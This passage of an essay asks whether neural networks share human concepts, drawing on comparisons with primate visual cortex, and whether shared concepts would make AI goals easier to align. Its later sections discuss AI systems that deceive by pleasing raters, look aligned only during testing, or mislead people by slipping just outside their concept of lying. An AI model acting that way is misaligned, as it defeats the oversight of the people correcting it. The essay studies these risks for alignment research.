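Networks may also agree with brains because people shaped the networks. Engineers borrowed the convolutional design from visual cortex, photographers decided what to photograph and how to frame it, and annotators supplied the labels. These influences probably raise the scores, but the evidence suggests that none of them is essential:

- Vision transformers lack most of the built-in resemblance to visual cortex, yet they match it about as well as convolutional networks do when they have enough training data.
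- Networks trained without labels reach similar scores.
- A network trained on video from cameras worn by children, which no photographer composed, scored almost as well as one trained on standard videos.

The networks still have similar training images, which show scenes people encounter, mostly at the distances and sizes at which people see them. Even the network trained only on microscope images of cells became more like the brain, so some of the agreement probably comes from regularities in the world. But a regularity found in almost any picture, such as the way edges continue, is very different from a concept like "animal".

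For language models, the human influence is much harder to remove. If Cannell is right about distillation, we should expect a system trained on human text to learn human-like concepts whether or not any other learner would find them.

### Disagreement without alien concepts

The differences between networks and primates could also result from how researchers trained and built the networks. Most image networks have learned from still pictures and from far less varied experience than a person has. Their signals also travel in only one direction, whereas the brain has many connections that carry signals back to earlier areas. If these limits explain the inhuman errors, more advanced systems may not make the same errors.

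Evidence for each explanation is mixed. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, more training data made networks' mistakes more human-like but did not bring them closer to monkeys. Training on video only modestly improved predictions of IT's later responses. Feedback within the brain could explain why networks predict those responses less well when monkeys are performing a task, but adding recurrence to networks trained on still pictures did not improve their predictions of late responses.

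The table compares the main findings with what we would expect if AI systems came to share human concepts, if they developed alien ones, or if the results came mostly from the networks' training and design and the researchers' methods.

| Finding | Shared concepts | Alien concepts | Training, design and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architectures reach similar brain scores | Expected | Unexpected | Expected, since they learned from similar pictures |
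| The match with visual cortex levels off as networks improve | Unexpected | Expected | Expected, if still pictures have little more to teach |
| Robust networks agree with one another much more than with monkeys | Unexpected | Possible | Expected, since they share a training method |
| Early networks favour texture, and some later ones favour shape | Expected, as confusion fades | Unexpected | Expected, since cropping and blur change the preference |
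| Tiny changes that fool networks hardly affect people | Expected only in weaker networks | Expected | Expected, since ordinary training does not prevent it |
| Changes designed with robust networks alter what people see | Expected | Unexpected | Expected, if they add visible parts of another animal |
| Images that match in a network's late layers look like noise to people | Unexpected | Expected | Expected, if training leaves each network with its own quirks |
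| Human captions help to predict activity in monkey IT | Expected | Unexpected | Partly expected, since captions list what is in the picture |
| Networks need teaching to group objects as people do, but learn quickly | First half unexpected | Second half unexpected | Expected, since labels do not reward broad groupings |

The last column fits the findings best, but the comparison is unfair. That column combines many separate explanations, so someone who favours it can choose whichever fits each finding. Each of the other two columns is a single hypothesis that the evidence could contradict. Even so, we cannot use most of these findings alone to decide between shared and alien concepts, because ordinary facts about training would have produced them either way.

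The results on captions and robust networks are the most informative. Monkeys have no language, so the overlap between their IT cortex and human descriptions would be hard to explain if only humans divided scenes into objects. The agreement among robust networks shows that artificial systems can converge on representations that differ from those of primates. The evidence therefore favours partly shared concepts for visible objects. Networks and primates share many useful features, but they weight them differently and use them to draw different boundaries.

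### From image classifiers to advanced AI

Unlike an image classifier, which must choose from a fixed list of labels after a single pass through the picture, a current multimodal model can answer in its own words, say that it is unsure, or reason about what it sees. It has also learned from human text, so it should group objects by meaning more as people do. Its vision may differ less from a classifier's. In the 2024 tests, most multimodal models had nearly the same shape bias as the image networks inside them, so a flaw in those networks could carry over. Most published comparisons with people used models that are now several generations old, so there is little direct evidence about the newest ones.

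The case for alien minds now draws on evidence from language models as well as image classifiers. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that conversations between several models can turn into very strange gibberish, and that GPT-5 could write terrible prose that other models judged delightful. The second example resembles the finding about robust networks, since the models again agree with one another but not with people.

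Lists like this are as selective as Cannell's list of human-like weaknesses. Anyone who counts a bizarre conversation as evidence for alien concepts should also count sensible conversations as evidence against alien concepts. But sensible behaviour is weaker evidence of human-like concepts in an AI system than in a person. Krueger points out that developers train AI systems to imitate human language and win human approval, so a system could behave like a person without having human-like concepts.

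The inference is even weaker for systems that surpass people. *Natural Categories Update* makes an optimistic case based on textual inversion, a technique that uses a few pictures of an object or style to find the corresponding point inside an image generator. The post considers the hypothesis that any concept we can convey with a few words or pictures to someone who already has it also has a place inside a trained network.

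A reader replied that training on human-made data rewards networks for dividing the data up as people do. MuZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself, had no such reward. The reader expected AI systems to become much harder to interpret just as they passed human level, because people can't supply examples of reasoning better than their own. Cannell's distillation argument likewise applies less to what a system learns from its own experience.

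Brain recordings cannot show what an advanced AI's new concepts would be like, because primates have no neurons that encode concepts they lack. A poor match with the brain could mean that a network has learned something better than the human concept or that it has taken a shortcut. Linsley and colleagues reported that brain match declined among the most accurate networks, which is the closest result so far to the fall that Olah predicted. But some of those networks relied on backgrounds and watermarks, which suggests confused concepts rather than crisp alien ones.

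Whether a fall occurs may also depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects problems mainly with theoretical and specialised concepts. It points out that we have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of fundamental physics but not their concept of a dog. There may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. A specialised concept is needed only for its purpose, as the concept of a pawn is needed only for chess.

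Wentworth, commenting on McDougall's review, expected that people could learn to use unfamiliar AI concepts, at least until AI systems had enough computing power to handle abstractions too large for a human brain. Learning them could still be slow. The essay compares the problem to that of a modern physicist explaining a collection of electronics to people in the year 500.

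## Would shared concepts make an AI's goals easier to align?

The comparisons with visual cortex concern things that monkeys and people can see, but the instructions that matter most for alignment involve concepts such as harm and consent. A photograph can show a patient signing a consent form, but not whether the patient understood it or felt free to refuse. A network that learned "consent" from such pictures might just detect signatures, as the wolf classifier detected snow. Even an AI with the right concept of harm might not try to avoid causing it.

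### Alignment by default

Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that ordinary training might happen to produce an AI that pursues human values. The argument starts with a simulation of every molecule in a forest, which would contain everything there is to know about the trees. Finding a tree in it would take a long description of which molecules count. Yet networks trained only to predict their data often have a single unit, or a direction in the activity of a few units, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. A network can't track every molecule, so it stores the summary that is useful for prediction.

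The same could be true of human values. An AI that predicts the world well has to predict people, and Wentworth suggests that a person's values are part of the information in the abstraction of that person, much as a branching pattern is part of the abstraction of a tree. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

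The AI would then have to act on that representation. Suppose developers train a second learner on people's ratings of its behaviour and give it access to the first network. Ratings are only a proxy for what people value, so a learner that fitted them perfectly would learn to please the raters, even when they were mistaken. But if the ratings are noisy, the easiest way to predict them may be to use the representation of human values already in the first network. The data would have to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the raters made their judgements. Wentworth concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

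He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the first one did. Multiplying by the first step's 70 per cent chance gives 7 to 14 per cent, and his overall estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected the main failure to be that developers would try things, keep what seemed to work, and so select systems that only looked aligned. An AI trained on human text will also represent what people say about their values, and what they say may fit the ratings better than the values themselves do.

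The visual evidence supports only the starting point of this argument. Simple decoders can read object categories from both IT and image networks, so simple representations of visible things are common, but none of the experiments looked for a representation of values. Commenting later on McDougall's review, Wentworth put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85 per cent or more, but he was less sure about values themselves, partly because they differ so much between cultures. An AI could therefore share our concepts of a child and a forest without representing how much each matters to us.

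### If natural abstraction fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what would follow if natural abstraction failed completely. Developers could not give an AI human values, or get it to follow instructions as people mean them, because its internal terms could not reliably express either. An AI that wanted to keep humans around might replace us with something that fit its own concept of "human" and used fewer resources. Researchers who examined its activity would find only rough correlations with human concepts. Wentworth writes that a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. If natural abstraction mostly holds, these approaches to alignment become possible, though none is guaranteed to work.

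For objects, the evidence suggests that a network's concepts can be at least partly translated into people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues needed only a linear transformation to bring one network's measures of similarity close to people's judgements. But that network had learned from captions, and the test used ordinary photographs. Wentworth's argument requires a translation that stays faithful in unusual cases, and even robust networks often disagreed with people on images designed to expose differences.

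### Concepts that depend on the judge

Yudkowsky replied to the post that agreement about objects is the easy part. He expected an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they concern what one can do with things, and much more when they are "reflective", meaning their boundaries depend on the mind that applies them. His example was "easy to understand", which is a function *g*(*x*, *j*) of a proof *x* and the person or AI *j* judging it, whereas being a tree is roughly a function *f*(*x*) of the object alone. An AI that never experiences effort might lack this concept and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method would solve them.

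Yudkowsky thinks that both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) are heavily reflective. If he is right, an AI could learn everything about trees and electrons without getting any closer to learning the concepts needed for alignment.

Some readers answered that people are part of the world too, so an AI that predicts human behaviour has to learn *g* with a human as the judge, regardless of what the AI itself finds easy. One reader expected efficient models of people to represent their values fairly explicitly, because predicting what people will do takes little computation if you treat them as pursuing goals. This seems right for consent, which depends on what another person understands and wants, so an AI could learn about it by studying people. The same reader did not expect these representations to shape the AI's own goals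 by default.

One result from the visual experiments weakly supports Yudkowsky's view. In Kamitani's comparison, networks and human brains agreed best on how alive a thing looks and much less on whether a person could hold or ride it. That fits the prediction that differences grow once a concept involves action. However, those networks had never handled anything, and a system that acts in the world might do better. The visual experiments provide no evidence about reflective concepts. Cats are convenient for experiments because whether a picture shows one hardly depends on who is looking, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to values.

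### The most cat-like image

Suppose that an AI's concept of a good action is wrong about one action in a million, and that it scores those actions above all others. If the AI uses the concept to judge actions that other people propose, it will make a mistake about once in a million times. If it searches through ten million actions and takes the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks a bad one is

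1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 99.995 per cent

A concept is equally accurate whether or not an AI optimises for it, but small errors at its edge could matter much more when the AI does. Writers on alignment worry that pursuing slightly wrong values hard enough could produce a world that people consider worthless, a problem they call the fragility of value.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes score higher than the right answers. Someone proposed a test of this assumption in an online debate about an earlier essay by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. Adversarial examples show that a network's concepts can differ dramatically from ours, but perhaps only an attacker would find the differences. An AI pursuing a goal looks for the highest score, not for a way to fool itself. The proposed test is therefore to find the image that most strongly activates a network's concept of "cat" and see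 whether it looks like a cat to us. If it does, then by analogy the world that an AI scores highest might look good to us too.

Ordinary networks give their highest scores for a concept to images that people don't recognize as that concept. Nobody can check every possible image to find the true maximum, but Salvatore and colleagues' searches for a network's perceptual manifolds come close enough to test this. The resulting "cats" still looked like noise to people, and in CLIP such images scored higher than typical photographs. Ordinary photographs of bedrooms score far below the image that CLIP scores highest as a bedroom.

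Robust networks do better but don't clearly pass. Only some of their samples began to look like animals. People often recognised the intended category in the images Gaziv and colleagues built from noise, but they chose from a short list. Neither search was designed to find the true maximum, and a longer one could make the images either clearer or stranger.

We don't know whether people would pass this test. Guo and colleagues' altered pictures activated sites in a monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex more strongly than pictures from the categories that normally activate those sites most, usually without looking like those categories. But a single site is not a concept, and nobody can run a similar search for pictures on a whole human brain.

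### Typical faces and ideal faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared human values to human faces. A description of a face that omitted the nose would be seriously wrong, but image generators that learn from examples don't make such errors. Grace suggested that AI systems might learn values equally well. Nate Soares replied that what matters is whether the image the model rates as most face-like looks human.

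Generating a picture of a cat is a different operation from searching for the image that a system scores highest as a cat. A generator produces pictures that resemble its training data, so it avoids the strange images that a classifier would score highest. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, said that asking ChatGPT for the "maximally cat picture" produces an ordinary cat. This shows that the system can draw a cat on request, but not what a search for its highest-scoring cat would find.

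One defender of Grace's argument suggested that an AI could plan the way an image generator draws, by combining a sense of which plans are realistic with a sense of which are good. A critic answered that this would favor familiar plans over better ones, because the best plans may be unlike anything in the training data. Reznik and colleagues' experiment suggests a further limit, since robust networks often disagreed with people even about images that came from a generator. Restricting a search to natural-looking candidates can exclude noise without removing disagreements about the boundaries of concepts.

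### Does the AI have to maximise anything?

In the essay behind the talk, Carlsmith argues that a safe AI need not maximise concepts like honesty. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. An AI could likewise use its concepts to rule out actions. Its task would then resemble recognising new photographs of cats, which networks do well even though adversarial examples can fool them.

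Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI would be dangerous only if the two concepts differed in a situation where dishonesty could do great harm. They might, but that doesn't follow just because they differ somewhere. Carlsmith adds that people have argued at length that value is fragile but have hardly argued that corrigibility is.

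A filter can still fail when an AI searches for the best action. Suppose the AI chooses the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*), its progress on a task, among those with *h*(*a*) ≤ *t*, where *h*(*a*) is its estimate of the harm and *t* is the most it will accept. The search will tend to find errors in *h* wherever a harmful action helps with the task, even though it does not target those errors. Carlsmith discusses this as the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". For example, an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to mislead people that falls just outside its concept of lying. An audience member at the talk suggested that image classifiers cope well with new photographs because they involve no search, and Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry.

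Experiments on vision show that a network can sort new photographs well using a concept that fails badly when someone searches hard for images it gets wrong. By analogy, an AI with an imperfect concept of harm would be safer using it to reject actions than to rank them, and safer still if it did not search too hard for actions that get past the concept.

### Knowing and caring

Carlsmith also argues that learning human concepts makes an AI more likely to have human-like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who spread their genes but produced people who want other things. Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. An AI that learns from human text acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before its motives are fully formed, so training can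 build motives out of those concepts.

The standard objection is that an AI may know exactly what we mean and not care. A swindler, for example, needs to understand trust well in order to exploit it. Carlsmith accepts that understanding a concept does not guarantee being motivated by it, and claims only that it makes this more likely. Motives that are human-like in the sense of using human concepts also need not be good. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have such motives if its concept of a paperclip matched ours.

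Carlsmith also points out that, by late 2025, fairly basic training had produced assistants that behaved reasonably well in many new situations, and that he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. This is some evidence for the optimistic view, but an AI that understood people's wishes without sharing them could also behave well during testing. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that current methods produce alien motives, and thinks relying on much smarter systems with such motives would be extremely dangerous.

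Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree less about whether an AI can be given a chosen goal than about whether it would share human concepts. Yudkowsky doubts that current methods can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even one easily expressed in the AI's own concepts. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either. He has suggested finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and redirecting it towards a human concept represented elsewhere in the same system. This would work only if the AI had the concept, so shared concepts would make alignment easier but wouldn't be enough to achieve it.

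Comparisons with visual cortex can't show whether an AI cares about what it understands. In the experiment with blended cats and dogs, a monkey's IT encoded the pictures similarly whether or not the monkey had to sort them. Even if a network matched IT perfectly, we would learn almost nothing from it about what the monkey wanted, though we would learn a lot about what the monkey saw.
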